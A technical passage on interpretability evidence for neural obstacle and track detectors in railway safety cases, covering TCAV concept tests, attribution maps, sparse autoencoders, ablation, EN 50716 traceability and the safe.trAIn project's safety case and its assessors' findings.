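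Both results are correct, because they measure different things. The gradient shows that making the outline slightly clearer or fainter would not change the detector's output, while the removal test shows that removing it would. This difference is the best defence against the charge that attribution methods contradict each other. It also means the supplier must state what it wants to know. Small changes matter for a claim about camera noise, but removing the rails is more relevant to a claim that the detector depends on rails rather than masts.

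The defence does not cover a method that gives different explanations for the same input. Fraunhofer IPA (2021), a manufacturing research institute, compared nine explanation techniques, including SHAP and LRP, and made stability one of its three main criteria, meaning that the same problem should always get the same explanation. Methods that estimate from random samples can fail this test unless the supplier fixes the sample or makes it large enough. A stable method may still be wrong. An edge filter, for example, always produces the same map for the same image, but that map does not depend on the detector.

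Agreement between attribution methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods may share the same error. When Weiß and colleagues reviewed the metrics in safe.trAIn, they counted those that work on similar principles only once, and noted that it is often hard to tell how closely two metrics are related. An assessor could treat two attribution methods that agree like two obstacle detectors that might share a blind spot. A gradient map and a removal test therefore make a better pair than two gradient methods that highlight the same rail.

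### Signals, wheels and tables of data

Other railway uses of attribution are mostly easier to check than obstacle detection. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that engineers apply methods that explain single outputs to production-grade algorithms. Its two examples are Staino and colleagues (2022), who detect and recognise wayside signals, and Trilla and colleagues, who classify wheel-tread defects from pictures. It also mentions using explanations to find the root cause of an incident.

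Engineers know in advance that the lit lamp is the part of a signal image that should matter. If the map instead highlighted the mast or the bridge behind it, the network might have memorised that this particular signal is usually green. An engineer could test that by turning the lamp red in the picture and changing nothing else. An inspector can examine the part of a wheel that the map highlights, but nobody can make a similar check for a person on the track while the train is approaching.

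Attribution is more reliable for small tables of data than for images. The same paper describes how Lee and colleagues (2021) used SHAP on a model that predicts from nine features whether passengers prefer an express or a local train. Nine features have only 2⁹ = 512 combinations, so a computer can try them all instead of sampling. Each feature also has a name, so nobody has to interpret a patch of bright pixels. Fault detectors that use a few sensor readings, such as temperature and vibration, could benefit too. A supplier would still need to be careful with correlated readings, because combinations that never occur in service, such as a cold bearing with the vibration of an overheated one, can distort the result.

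## Concept tests and the analysis of internal features

An attribution map can show that a detector responded to the pixels of a vest, but not whether the colour, the brightness or the outline mattered. In a concept test, an engineer first chooses a concept, such as "reflective vest", and then measures whether it influences the network's output across many images.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the best-known concept test. TCAV works on a finished network without retraining it, which suits a safety case that covers one exact version of the network.

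### From example images to a score

The engineer first collects pictures that show the concept, plus a set of random pictures for comparison. The concept need not be one of the labels the network learned. Kim and colleagues ran some of their experiments with only 30 concept pictures, which they found with a search engine.

The engineer then picks one layer of the network, runs all the pictures through the network and records the layer's activations, which are the numbers its units output. A simple program fits a flat boundary between the activations for the concept pictures and those for the random pictures. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the arrow at right angles to this boundary, pointing to the concept's side.

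The next step uses ordinary test images of the class in question, for instance people. For each image x, the engineer calculates how fast the "person" score would change if the activations moved in the direction of the concept:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

Here f(x) stands for the layer's activations, h for the rest of the network, which turns them into a score, and v for the CAV, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this directional derivative is positive:

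TCAV = (images with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class).

In a layer with only two units, the vest pictures might have average activations of (2.0, 1.6) and the random pictures (1.2, 1.0). If both groups scatter evenly around their averages, the CAV points along the difference, (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1. The table shows this CAV applied to five images of people.

| Image | Gradient ∇h | S(x) | Positive? |
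| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.70 | Yes |
| 3 | (0.6, −0.3) | 0.30 | Yes |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.22 | Yes |
| 5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.10 | No |

The vest direction raises the "person" score in four of the five images, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept usually raises the output, a score near 0 means it usually lowers it, and 0.5 is neutral. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so it would still be 0.8 if the four positive values were all 0.001.

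Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image classifiers, GoogleNet and Inception V3, and got results that match common sense, such as that red is important for fire engines and stripes are important for zebras. Unlike those networks, which give one answer for a whole picture, a railway detector gives many answers for different places in the picture, so the engineer must also decide which of them the score h should represent.

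### Encoded and used are different things

*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two questions that people easily confuse, whether the network encodes the concept and whether it uses the concept for its output. The answer to the first depends on how accurately the boundary separates the two sets of pictures, and the answer to the second depends on S.

A layer with 64 × 64 cells and 256 numbers per cell has about a million activations. With so many dimensions and only 60 pictures, a flat boundary can separate almost any two sets of pictures, even random ones. The boundary's accuracy is therefore meaningful only on pictures that the program did not use to fit it.

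The shape version of the earlier two-unit network shows that a layer can encode a concept the network doesn't use. Suppose one layer passes on both the outline s and the reflectiveness v, and the rest of the network calculates 2s − 1. A boundary on v separates vests from coats perfectly, so the layer encodes vests. But the gradient of 2s − 1 is (2, 0) and the vest direction is (0, 1), so S is zero for every image and the network doesn't use the vest information.

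TCAV counts only positive values, so an unused concept gets a score of 0, just like a concept that always lowers the output. In practice an unused concept can also score 1, because the engineer estimates the direction from a limited number of images. If the estimate is (0.01, 1), S is 0.02 for every image and the TCAV score is 1, but if it is (−0.01, 1), the score is 0.

More pictures would reduce the error in the direction, but its sign would still be random. Schnoor and colleagues show that the score of a neutral concept can stay unstable however many pictures the engineer adds. This is a problem for a safety case, where a typical claim would be that a concept is neutral, for example that the detector does not depend on vests.

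Their remedy replaces the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each image contributes Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the value rises from 0 to 1. With α = 1, the two estimates above give 0.51 and 0.49, both clearly neutral, while a strong influence of S = 2 gives 0.98. They also question the common practice of dividing the concept pictures among several CAVs and averaging the scores. One CAV trained on all the pictures can match the average with no more variation.

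### Comparing with random concepts

Any set of pictures produces a CAV, even if the pictures have no recognisable concept in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test rejects the hypothesis that the average TCAV score is 0.5.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a stricter comparison. The engineer also trains CAVs to separate one random set from another, then tests whether the concept's average score differs from the average for these random CAVs, with a p-value below 0.01. The engineer measures the random CAVs' average instead of assuming it is 0.5, although it is often very close to that.

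A concept can pass such a test even if its influence is weak. Suppose the 500 scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009, so the average is more than three standard errors above 0.5 and passes easily. An assessor would still be unlikely to conclude that the component depends on vests, because 0.53 is so close to 0.5.

The test may also pass concepts that mean nothing. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) reports a false positive rate of 100% for TCAV's t-test, and attributes it to the test underestimating how much the results for meaningless directions vary. The paper proposes a permutation test instead, in which the engineer repeatedly shuffles the labels "concept" and "random" among the pictures, fits a new direction and measures its influence. If 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce a direction with at least as much influence as the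 real concept's, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.004.

That would not be enough for a supplier who tests ten concepts in five layers. With 50 tests, the usual correction lowers the limit from 0.05 to 0.001, and each test then needs at least 1,000 shuffles to be able to reach it. The permutation test is still the better choice for a safety case, because the supplier can state the test's false alarm rate in advance.

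Neither test detects when the pictures have something in common besides the concept. If someone took all 30 vest pictures in bright sunshine, the CAV may point towards sunshine, and it will do so in all 500 runs. Kim and colleagues offer two safeguards. The engineer can sort other pictures by their similarity to the CAV and check which come first. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes came first. The engineer can also train the CAV on two related concepts, such as people in vests against people in dark coats on the same track in the same light, so that sunshine no longer separates the sets.

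### The results from safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project applied TCAV to a track detector and an obstacle detector. Zeller's reason is that even when a network performs well, somebody must check that it has learned the relevant concepts, such as those of the operational design domain (ODD). Meller and colleagues list "ODD concept coverage" among the project's 20 metrics, under explainability and transparency.

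For track, the engineers tested a set of basic visual concepts and found that the network had learned all of them. This is reassuring about those concepts, but a network can respond to rails in general and still fail to recognise them under snow, so concept coverage does not directly measure how often the detector finds the track. Zeller gives no scores, and a score of 0.55 would be much weaker evidence that the network had learned a concept than a score of 0.95.

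In the test on obstacles, the engineers asked whether the network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". They found both concepts for the class "obstacle" in one of the layers, with identical scores. They concluded that the "obstacle" class relied on context that the vehicle and human pictures shared.

Identical scores do not establish that reading, though it is plausible. Suppose a layer has separate directions for the rail scene, for people and for vehicles. The CAV for "human on rail" might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the CAV for "vehicle on rail" might be (0.8, 0, 0.6). The table shows S for two very different detectors.

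| What raises the "obstacle" score | Gradient | S for "human on rail" | S for "vehicle on rail" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the rail scene | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| People and vehicles equally | (0, 1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both detectors give identical results for the two concepts. If this holds for every test image, the TCAV score is 1 in all four cases, because it depends only on the sign of the directional derivative. But one detector ignores people and vehicles, while the other responds to them correctly.

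The engineer could tell the two detectors apart by replacing the random pictures with pictures of the same track without the person. The rail scene would then no longer distinguish the two sets of pictures, and the CAV would become (0, 1, 0). S would be 0 for the detector that responds only to the scene and 1 for the one that responds to people.

A shared context could also be harmless, or even useful. The network might have learned to respond to anything that interrupts the line of the rails. It could then find a fallen tree or a sofa that nobody included in the training pictures, but it might miss a child standing between the rails without covering either of them. An engineer could test that with staged pictures. The TCAV result is useful for suggesting such tests, whatever its value as proof.

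When a concept is missing, the project's remedy is to retrain the network with pictures that contain it, and the engineers tested this. A higher concept score after retraining would show that the extra pictures changed the network internally, but not that the detector misses fewer people. To show that, the supplier needs to measure recall before and after retraining. If the team keeps choosing pictures until the concept score rises, the score also stops being independent evidence.

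Zeller calls TCAV the only global method available, meaning that it describes how the network treats a class of inputs instead of a single image. The keynote also counts in its favour that it makes the model more transparent to a certifying party, and that people who are not data scientists can follow it easily. Against this stand three reservations:

- TCAV takes a great deal of computing.
- Some models do not support the calculations.
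- Clear guidance on how to interpret the scores and where to set thresholds is missing.

The computation is heavy mostly because of repetition. Testing 20 concepts in 10 layers with 500 runs each means fitting 100,000 boundaries, each in a space that may have a million dimensions. The second reservation arises because calculating S requires a gradient all the way from the layer to the score. A detector that applies a hard rule partway through, such as discarding all candidates below a limit, may not have a useful gradient.

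The lack of thresholds is the most serious reservation for certification. An assessor who receives a score of 0.7 for "human on rail" has no agreed way to tell whether that is good. A higher score is not always better, since a supplier would want a score near 0.5 for "reflective vest". The requirements for computing and gradients are easier to meet, because computing gets cheaper and a supplier can choose a network that has gradients.

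TCAV also overlaps with attribution maps, even though its output is different. Weiß and colleagues, comparing methods for safe.trAIn, describe the concept coverage metric as similar to Grad-CAM because both rely on gradients, so agreement between the two adds little evidence. Grad-CAM does not need predefined concepts, but Weiß and colleagues do not think this is necessarily an advantage for explaining the network.

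### Finding features without naming them first

A concept test can check only for concepts that somebody has thought of. For example, if nobody thinks of a person under a tarpaulin, the pictures needed to test for that concept won't be collected. Other methods search the network for whatever features it has learned, and people name those features afterwards.

The obvious place to look is the single unit, or neuron. Engineers can collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly and see what they have in common. But a layer often represents more things than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to vests, wet rails and yellow machines. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to pull such mixtures apart. It turns the activations a into a long list of features, most of which should be zero for any one image, and then rebuilds the activations from them:

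zₖ = max(0, wₖ · a + bₖ),  â = Σₖ zₖdₖ.

Here zₖ is the strength of feature k and dₖ is the direction that the feature adds to the activations. Training chooses w, b and d to make

|a − â|² + λ Σₖ zₖ

as small as possible. The first part rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The constant λ sets the balance.

A layer with two neurons shows why the penalty helps and how it can mislead. Suppose a vest adds (1, 0) to the activations, a wet rail adds (0, 1) and a signal post adds (0.7, 0.7). An image with activations of (0.7, 0.7) then has two exact reconstructions. One uses the post with strength 1, and the other uses the vest and the wet rail with strength 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4. The penalty is lower for the post, which gives the right answer if the image shows a post and the wrong one if it shows a vest and a wet rail.

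This is usually right if posts are common and people on wet rails are rare, but the autoencoder would wrongly report a post when a track worker in a vest is standing in the rain. The combinations that matter most for safety are often rare, so the features can be least reliable in the cases an assessor would most like to use them for.

The features also depend on how the autoencoder is set up and trained. If it learns a longer list of features, a single "vest" feature may split into "vest by day" and "vest at night". Training it again from a different random start can produce a different list for the same detector. A supplier would need to show which features appear in every training run, and base its claims only on those.

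Even a stable feature does not come with a name. Automatic labelling finds the description that best fits the images that activate the feature most, using a network such as CLIP that has learned to match pictures with words. SemanticLens, published in 2025, similarly places a network's neurons in the space of meanings that a model like CLIP has learned, so an engineer can type "reflective vest" and find the neurons that respond to it. This would let a supplier search a detector for shortcuts without first collecting pictures of each one.

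Results from railway images suggest caution about automatic neuron labels. Weiß and colleagues used CLIP to describe people cut out of pictures, including some from RailSem19, a public set of railway scenes. They labelled images rather than neurons, but automatic neuron labelling relies on the same ability. CLIP did well on synthetic pictures, where the team controlled the lighting and the appearance of the people, but clearly worse on real ones. It was fairly good at identifying age and gender, but had difficulty with clothing, accessories and posture when these did not stand out.

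Clothing and posture are the attributes that matter for a person in a dark coat or one who is crouching. A feature that responds to crouching people might therefore get the label "person", and an engineer searching for "crouching" would not find it. The team improved accuracy by describing each attribute in several ways and discarding uncertain labels, but then missed more cases. They also had people check some of the labels, and they warn that poor labels could lead engineers to weaknesses that do not exist.

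A label also describes only the images that activate the feature most strongly. Suppose a feature's activation reaches 1.0 for vests and 0.4 for sunlit gravel. The 20 images with the highest activation all show vests, so the label will be "vests", although gravel may activate the feature a hundred times more often. Checking some images from the middle of the activation range would reveal this.

Analysts use circuit tracing to study how features produce one another. If an early feature has strength 0.8 and its connection to a later one has weight 0.5, it contributes 0.4 to the later one. Analysts can add up these contributions layer by layer and draw a diagram that runs from edges, through legs and shoulders, to the "person" score. With 1,000 features in each of three layers there are 10⁹ possible paths, so the program keeps only the strongest. The many weak paths it drops may matter together,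 as thousands of tiny changes did in the adversarial attack.

A closely related method, CLRP, got as far as a shortlist in safe.trAIn. It is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that makes a separate map for each class and lets the analyst trace which neurons that class activated. Weiß and colleagues, who considered it, noted that it needs a fair amount of computing, does not work for all types of network and explains only one input at a time. An explanation of one image of one person is far from enough to support a claim about all people on the track.

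Researchers have developed sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing mainly on language models and general-purpose image models, so a rail supplier would have to justify using these methods on its own detector under clause 4.9 of EN 50716. TCAV has already had a first trial on neural networks for railway use.

### Switching a feature off

All these methods can find a feature that is active whenever a person is in the picture, but this correlation does not show that the detector uses the feature. People on the track often appear alongside other things, such as tools, a parked vehicle or a level crossing, and a network may register these things without any effect on its output.

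Ablation directly tests whether a network's output depends on a particular internal feature. It resembles hiding part of an image, but the analyst switches off the feature inside the network, leaves everything else unchanged and measures how the output changes.

Suppose feature A is active in 95% of the images with people and feature B in only 40%. Switching A off leaves the detector's recall at 99%, while switching B off lowers it to 70%. The detector does not need A, even though an engineer going by correlation would have centred the safety argument on it. Because the analyst changed only B in the second test, the drop in recall must come from that change. An assessor can also repeat the experiment and get the same number without interpreting any images.

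A concept from TCAV can be switched off in the same way. In the earlier example, a vest picture had activations of (2.0, 1.6), and the vest direction was (0.8, 0.6). The activations reach 2.56 along that direction, against 1.56 for the average random picture. Subtracting the difference of 1.00 along the vest direction gives

(2.0, 1.6) − 1.00 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, 1.0),

which is the average of the random pictures. The network then continues as if it had seen no vest. Unlike TCAV's directional derivative, ablation also works where the score has levelled off and the gradient is zero.

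When switching off a feature, it is safer to set it to its average, or to its value in a similar image without the concept, than to zero. Some features are almost constant, say at 5 with small variations between images. Setting such a feature to zero gives the rest of the network an input it never had in training, so recall may collapse even if the variations carry no information. Setting it to 5 would change nothing in that case. It is also safer to compare the result with the effect of switching off a random feature of similar strength.

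A drop in performance after ablation can show that a detector uses a feature, but a single ablation without effect does not show that the detector never uses it. A second feature may substitute for the missing one, as with the track detector that needed only one of two rails.

Ablation results are easier to interpret when the test images are divided into groups. Suppose switching off the vest feature lowers recall from 99% to 60% for people in vests, while recall for people in dark coats stays at 98%. The detector uses vests when they are present and has some other way of finding people when they are not, which an engineer could accept. If recall for people in coats had been 55% from the start, the same ablation would help to explain the failure. In both cases, the ordinary test on people in coats shows whether there is a danger. Ablation helps to explain the result and gives some idea of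 which other people the detector is likely to miss.

### Tracing requirements to parts of a network

Thomas and Conrad propose using such methods to provide the traceability that EN 50716 requires. For each micro-ODD, such as the person lying on the track in the rain at dusk, the supplier would write down the required behaviour and illustrate it with representative inputs and their correct outputs. Explanation methods would then identify the elements of the network that "actively contribute" to meeting the requirement.

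They do not name a method, but their wording suggests ablation, since correlation cannot show that an element contributes anything. The supplier would switch off one feature at a time and measure recall in each micro-ODD. The table shows a possible result, using invented figures.

| Feature switched off | Lying, rain, dusk | Standing in a vest, daylight | Crouching in a dark coat, dusk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
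| None | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Reflective vest | 98% | 91% | 97% |
| Body outline | 61% | 74% | 58% |
| Legs | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Arms | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Legs and arms together | 72% | 95% | 80% |

The vest feature gives the kind of link an assessor would like to see because it affects only one requirement, whereas the body outline feature affects all three. Conventional programs also have subroutines that serve many requirements, so sharing is not a problem in itself. But such a subroutine has its own specification and tests, so the assessor can check it once and rely on it everywhere. Nobody has specified what the outline feature should do, and if most features turn out to be shared, the links will show little more than that the network detects people.

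The leg and arm features are redundant. If the supplier switches them off one at a time, neither seems to contribute anything, so the supplier would leave both out of the record even though the detector clearly needs one of them. Switching off features in pairs would reveal this, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. With 100 images in each of 1,024 micro-ODDs, testing every pair would take about 51 billion runs, or 1.6 years at 1,000 images a second. Many processors running in parallel could finish in a few days. Testing groups of three would take more than 300 times as long, and larger groups may also be redundant.

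With a small set of test images, the supplier could also overlook a relevant feature, because it would record no link for a feature that matters only for people who don't appear in those images.

Updates are harder to handle under the proposal than under ordinary traceability. When a programmer changes one subroutine, the links to all the others still hold. Retraining can change every parameter, so a feature that represented outlines may come to represent something else or be split across several new features. The supplier would have to rebuild the whole table for each version. A program could do most of that work, and comparing the old and new tables might be useful, for instance by showing that recall in the rain had come to depend on the vest feature.

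Traceability also has to run from features back to micro-ODDs. A network would have many features that no micro-ODD seems to need, and the supplier would have to show that they do not affect safety. The supplier could switch them all off at once and repeat the tests. If recall did not drop, it could remove them from the network, as a programmer deletes unused code, and put the smaller network on the train. That would be more convincing than arguing that the leftover features are harmless.

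Tracing requirements to features would not cover what the features fail to capture. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. If the detector finds 99% of people with its real activations but only 95% with the rebuilt ones, the features miss part of what the detector does, and no requirement is traced to that part.

More fundamentally, a link shows only that a part contributes. With the half-metre rule, the assessor can see that the number at the end of the link is correct. In a network, the link leads to a feature, and whether the feature does its job correctly must again be tested. Thomas and Conrad expect only a partial solution, which seems about right. At SIL 1 and SIL 2, a supplier could offer such a table together with the tests for each micro-ODD and record why it considers them an adequate alternative. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, where no alternative can replace traceability,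 a table with shared features, missed redundancies and an untraced remainder would not be enough.

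## How rail projects build interpretability into a safety case

A table that traces requirements to parts of a network would be only one item in a safety case. The German project safe.trAIn tried to work out what the other items should be and how they would fit together. From January 2022 to March 2025, its 16 partners developed a prototype obstacle detector for a driverless regional train and wrote an example safety case for it. Siemens led the project, which also included technology firms, Fraunhofer, two universities, the standards organisations DIN and VDE, and three TÜV companies. The TÜV companies helped define the requirements and then assessed the result.

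The partners did not aim for a complete safety case. Meller and colleagues explain that the prototype only had to be mature enough to show the general approach. Test data also arrived late, so the assessors received the final version only towards the end of the project.

### Five kinds of evidence

Zeller describes the safety case as resting on five pillars.

| Pillar | What the supplier has to show | Example from safe.trAIn |
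| --- | --- | --- |
| Processes | Development dealt with every known AI-specific problem | A list of 22 safety concerns |
| Redundancy | Different sensors and detectors make up for one another's mistakes | Cameras, laser scanners and a planned detector without AI |
| Understanding of causes | The system gives the right results for the right reasons | Attribution maps and concept tests |
| Testing | The system works in real and simulated scenarios | Runs towards dummies of people and cars in Berlin-Spandau |
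| Monitoring in operation | The system stays safe after approval | Detection of unfamiliar objects |

The pillars are supposed to compensate for one another's weaknesses. This is reasonable because no single kind of evidence is enough for a neural network, but it works only if the strong evidence covers the failure for which the other evidence is weak. For example, if the tests don't include a person lying on the track, a monitor that reacts to unfamiliar shapes might compensate, but even many convincing attribution maps of people standing in daylight would not.

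The project kept the structure of EN 50129 for the overall system's safety case and added AI-specific material, including an annex on the steps needed in each phase of a network's life. It also made a separate safety case for each learned component, drawn as a tree with a claim at the top, narrower claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

Software can update parts of such a tree automatically, which matters because suppliers will probably change a neural network more often than an interlocking. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues expect updates after anomalies in service, changes in the surroundings and new legal requirements (*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, 2023). The project demonstrated automatic validation reports for the track detector and for one of the components that combine sensor data.

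Interpretability evidence that experts must review would slow such updates down. A program can recalculate the overlap between an attribution map and the track for every new version, but an expert who spends two minutes on each of 1,000 maps needs 33 hours per version. A supplier could have experts review only the maps that changed most, provided it had shown that this selection catches the important changes.

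### Understanding causes, one component at a time

Zeller divides the work on understanding causes into three steps:

1. Engineers make each component's inputs and outputs observable, in proportion to its influence on safety.
2. They apply a suitable explanation method to each component, "if possible and meaningful".
3. A railway expert, supported by a specialist in perception systems, examines the behaviour in detail and has to find evidence that the system is suitable for use.

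The first step helps to locate a failure without any interpretability method. If the train does not brake for a person, the recorded outputs show whether the person detector missed the person, the track detector outlined the wrong track, or a later component discarded a correct detection. Engineers have a reason to analyse a detector only in the first two cases.

The second step lets the supplier leave out the explanation for a component when one is neither possible nor meaningful, and Zeller sets no minimum for components with a large influence on safety. An assessor would probably want a recorded reason for each omission, as EN 50716 requires when a supplier leaves out a highly recommended technique.

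The third step adds knowledge that the network's developers may lack. For example, a railway engineer might notice that a map highlights the wrong branch of a switch, where a computer-vision specialist might accept the map because it highlights rails.

Zeller concedes that full end-to-end explainability is not feasible, which is why the steps apply to single components. But correct components can still form a system that fails. Suppose the person detector finds someone standing midway between the rails at 300 m, and the track detector outlines the right track. If the laser scanner that measures the person's position is out of alignment by 0.3°, the system places the person

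300 m × tan 0.3° ≈ 1.6 m

to one side. That is about 0.9 m outside the nearest rail, where the Dutch test train would only have slowed down. Both detectors would have done the right thing for the right reason, and no attribution map of either would reveal the problem. A test of the complete system with a dummy at a known position would.

The project also built a person detector that is easier to explain by design. According to Meller and colleagues, this radial basis function network has only three layers. Each unit in the middle layer compares the input x with a stored pattern c:

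φ = exp(−|x − c|² / (2σ²)).

The result is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, and σ sets how quickly it falls. With σ = 1, a pattern at distance 1 gives 0.61 and one at distance 3 gives 0.01. The output is a weighted sum of these values, so an engineer can list the stored patterns behind a detection. If all of them came from people in vests, that would be a clear warning.

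However, the explanation is only as good as the measure of distance. If x consists of raw pixels, a slight shift of a person to the left may put x far from every stored pattern. If another network first turns the image into more useful numbers, the engineer has to explain that network as well.

### The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns

For the pillar on processes, the project developed the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns. The method starts from a list of AI-specific problems that could make a system less safe. The supplier then has to show that each concern is absent or under control. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to three concerns about the track detector.

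One concern is inaccurate labels. For example, one person might label only the metal rails as track while another labels the whole track bed. The supplier breaks this concern into sub-goals and gives each one a verifiable requirement with a yes-or-no answer. One sub-goal is to measure how labelling errors affect the network. The supplier trains the same type of network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately altered ones, and the difference in performance must stay below a limit. If the limit is 0.03 and the networks' overlaps with the true track are 0.90 and 0.88, the requirement is met. If the difference is too large, the supplier improves the labels and repeats the measurement.

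The list also includes "lack of explainability", which Schnitzer and colleagues define as inner workings too complex for people to understand. It is not one of their three worked examples. Zeller and Schnitzer assign it to the phase in which engineers train and verify the network, and count it among the concerns that existing methods can sufficiently mitigate. They cite a general 2021 survey of interpretability for those methods. They give no sub-goal, requirement or threshold, so an assessor could not tell from their account when the concern is resolved.

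Weiß and colleagues found very few metrics for explainability at the start of the project, but by the end Meller and colleagues listed seven under explainability and transparency. Some of the seven have little to do with how a network works. One, ECS, compares pairs of examples in a data set to find, among other things, similar images with very different labels. This is useful, but the result would be the same for every network trained on those data.

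The missing steps might look like this for a person detector.

| Step | Possible content |
| --- | --- |
| Concern | Lack of explainability |
| Sub-goal | The detector does not depend on reflective vests |
| Verifiable requirement | Recall falls by at most 1 percentage point when dark coats replace the vests in 1,000 test images |
| Metric | Difference in recall |
| Remedy | Retrain with more people in dark clothing |

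If recall falls from 99.2% to 98.6%, the detector passes. Anyone could run this test without analysing the network. An attribution map might have given the team the idea to test coats, but the evidence for the claim is the difference in recall.

The supplier could instead write a requirement about the inside of the network, such as a concept score for vests between 0.45 and 0.55. Checking this would also give a yes-or-no answer, but the supplier would have to show that networks within those limits miss fewer people in coats. Most attempts to turn explainability into a requirement probably face this difficulty, because a requirement about internal features, unlike one about behaviour that needs a test, needs proof that the features matter for safety.

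### Real and synthetic images inside the network

The Landscape contains one fully specified requirement about a network's internal workings, but it addresses a different concern, the use of synthetic images in testing. Real pictures of people and large objects in front of trains are scarce, so safe.trAIn also tested with synthetic ones. A network may process synthetic images differently from real ones, in which case good test results might be weak evidence of how it performs on real tracks.

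Schnitzer and colleagues set two sub-goals. The track detector must perform about equally well on both kinds of image, and its neurons must respond in similar ways. They added the second because a comparison of performance depends heavily on the images chosen. For the second sub-goal, engineers record which neurons are active for each image and compare how often each pattern occurs. They could measure the difference as

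Δ = ½ Σ |p_real − p_synthetic|,

where the sum covers all patterns and each p is the share of images that produce a pattern. Two neurons have four possible patterns. The next table uses invented figures.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Real images | Synthetic images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active | Active | 40% | 40% |
| Active | Inactive | 30% | 10% |
| Inactive | Active | 20% | 20% |
| Inactive | Inactive | 10% | 30% |

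The difference is ½ × (0 + 20 + 0 + 20) = 20%. With a limit of 10%, the synthetic images would fail even if the detector found the track equally well in both sets. That result would be valuable because suppliers want to use synthetic images for scenes they cannot photograph, where they have no performance on real images to compare with.

A large difference would not be conclusive, because the two neurons might respond to something harmless, such as the fine grain of a real camera's images. To check this, engineers could add grain to the synthetic images and repeat both measurements. A small difference is not conclusive either, since it covers only the layers and images the engineers chose.

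The project could not show that it had this concern under control. Zeller and Schnitzer write that they know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates that there is no gap between synthetic and real data.

### Other concerns that stayed open

Rare and difficult situations, known as corner cases, were another open concern. A supplier has to identify them within the operational design domain (ODD), show that the network copes with them, and reliably recognise unfamiliar scenes in service. If the detector always fails in a situation that makes up just 0.5% of encounters, those failures alone use half of the project's allowance of 1% missed obstacles.

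The project tried out PROWL, a method for recognising unfamiliar objects, which stores typical features of everything defined in the ODD and marks whatever does not match. Zeller's examples include a shopping cart and a signal box, neither of which was in the ODD for that experiment. Reacting to both would be safe, but a train that braked for every signal box would make little progress. Meller and colleagues say the main challenge is distinguishing real unfamiliar objects from background.

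The third open concern is a detector's uncertainty, which can come from a noisy image, gaps in what the network has learned or conditions outside the intended domain. Zeller said in a keynote that the project partly implemented calculating uncertainty and passing it from one component to the next, but Zeller and Schnitzer say the project did not address uncertainty. Both accounts may be right, because a program can pass on a confidence value of 90% without anyone having checked that such detections are correct 90% of the time.

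The last open concern was data drift, a gradual change in what the sensors record. Methods for detecting it exist, but the project did not apply them. The project dismissed the related concern of concept drift, a change in what the network should recognise, on the grounds that people will not evolve during the life of a train. But their clothing may well change. If a railway replaced orange vests with yellow ones, a detector that depended on orange could get worse even though the network had not changed. A concept test before approval could reveal that dependence, and the supplier could then require a new test whenever the railway changed its workers' clothing.

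Closing all 22 concerns would still not show that the detector meets the 1% target. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the Landscape does not estimate how likely a system is to cause harm, and they do not claim that the list is complete. But the list gives an assessor a systematic way to find gaps, and the method is more credible because the project reported four of them.

### What the assessors concluded

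Meller and colleagues report that the TÜV companies found the general approach plausible, with reservations because the system was only a prototype. The assessors' own reports are much more critical. Röhrig, writing for TÜV Rheinland, calls the method promising but finds the detector's performance insufficient and the safety case unconvincing in many respects. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the evidence was less mature than is usual for conventional software.

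Röhrig names three places where the argument was not yet convincing, possibly because resources and data were limited:

- the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds
- the meaning of attribution maps, which depends heavily on subjective interpretation
- the size of the tests and how well they represent real operation

The objection to attribution maps is serious because those maps were among the main methods for showing that the system does the right things for the right reasons. A supplier could partly answer it by measuring how far experts agree. Suppose two experts each judge 100 maps, and each finds 80 of them reasonable. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the maps. If they actually agree on 84%, they achieve half of the possible improvement over chance:

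(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

An assessor might consider that too low for safety evidence. Higher agreement would make the judgement less subjective, but both experts could still be wrong about what the network relies on.

The detector's range was also too short. TÜV NORD gives the required range as 600 m, about the distance the Dutch train would need to stop from 125 km/h. Maps are less informative at that distance. Even through a strong telephoto lens (focal length 10,000 pixels), a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide covers only about 28 × 8 pixels, so a map could hardly separate the vest from the outline. Conclusions from maps of people at 50 m may not apply at 600 m, because the network receives different information.

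Both assessors point out that the project did not examine whether its tools, in particular the training software, were fit for purpose. Röhrig notes that such tools often belong in class T3, which covers tools whose output contributes to the finished product. A compiler error may show up as a difference between the source code and the program's behaviour, but an error in training software is harder to notice because no source code describes how the network should behave.

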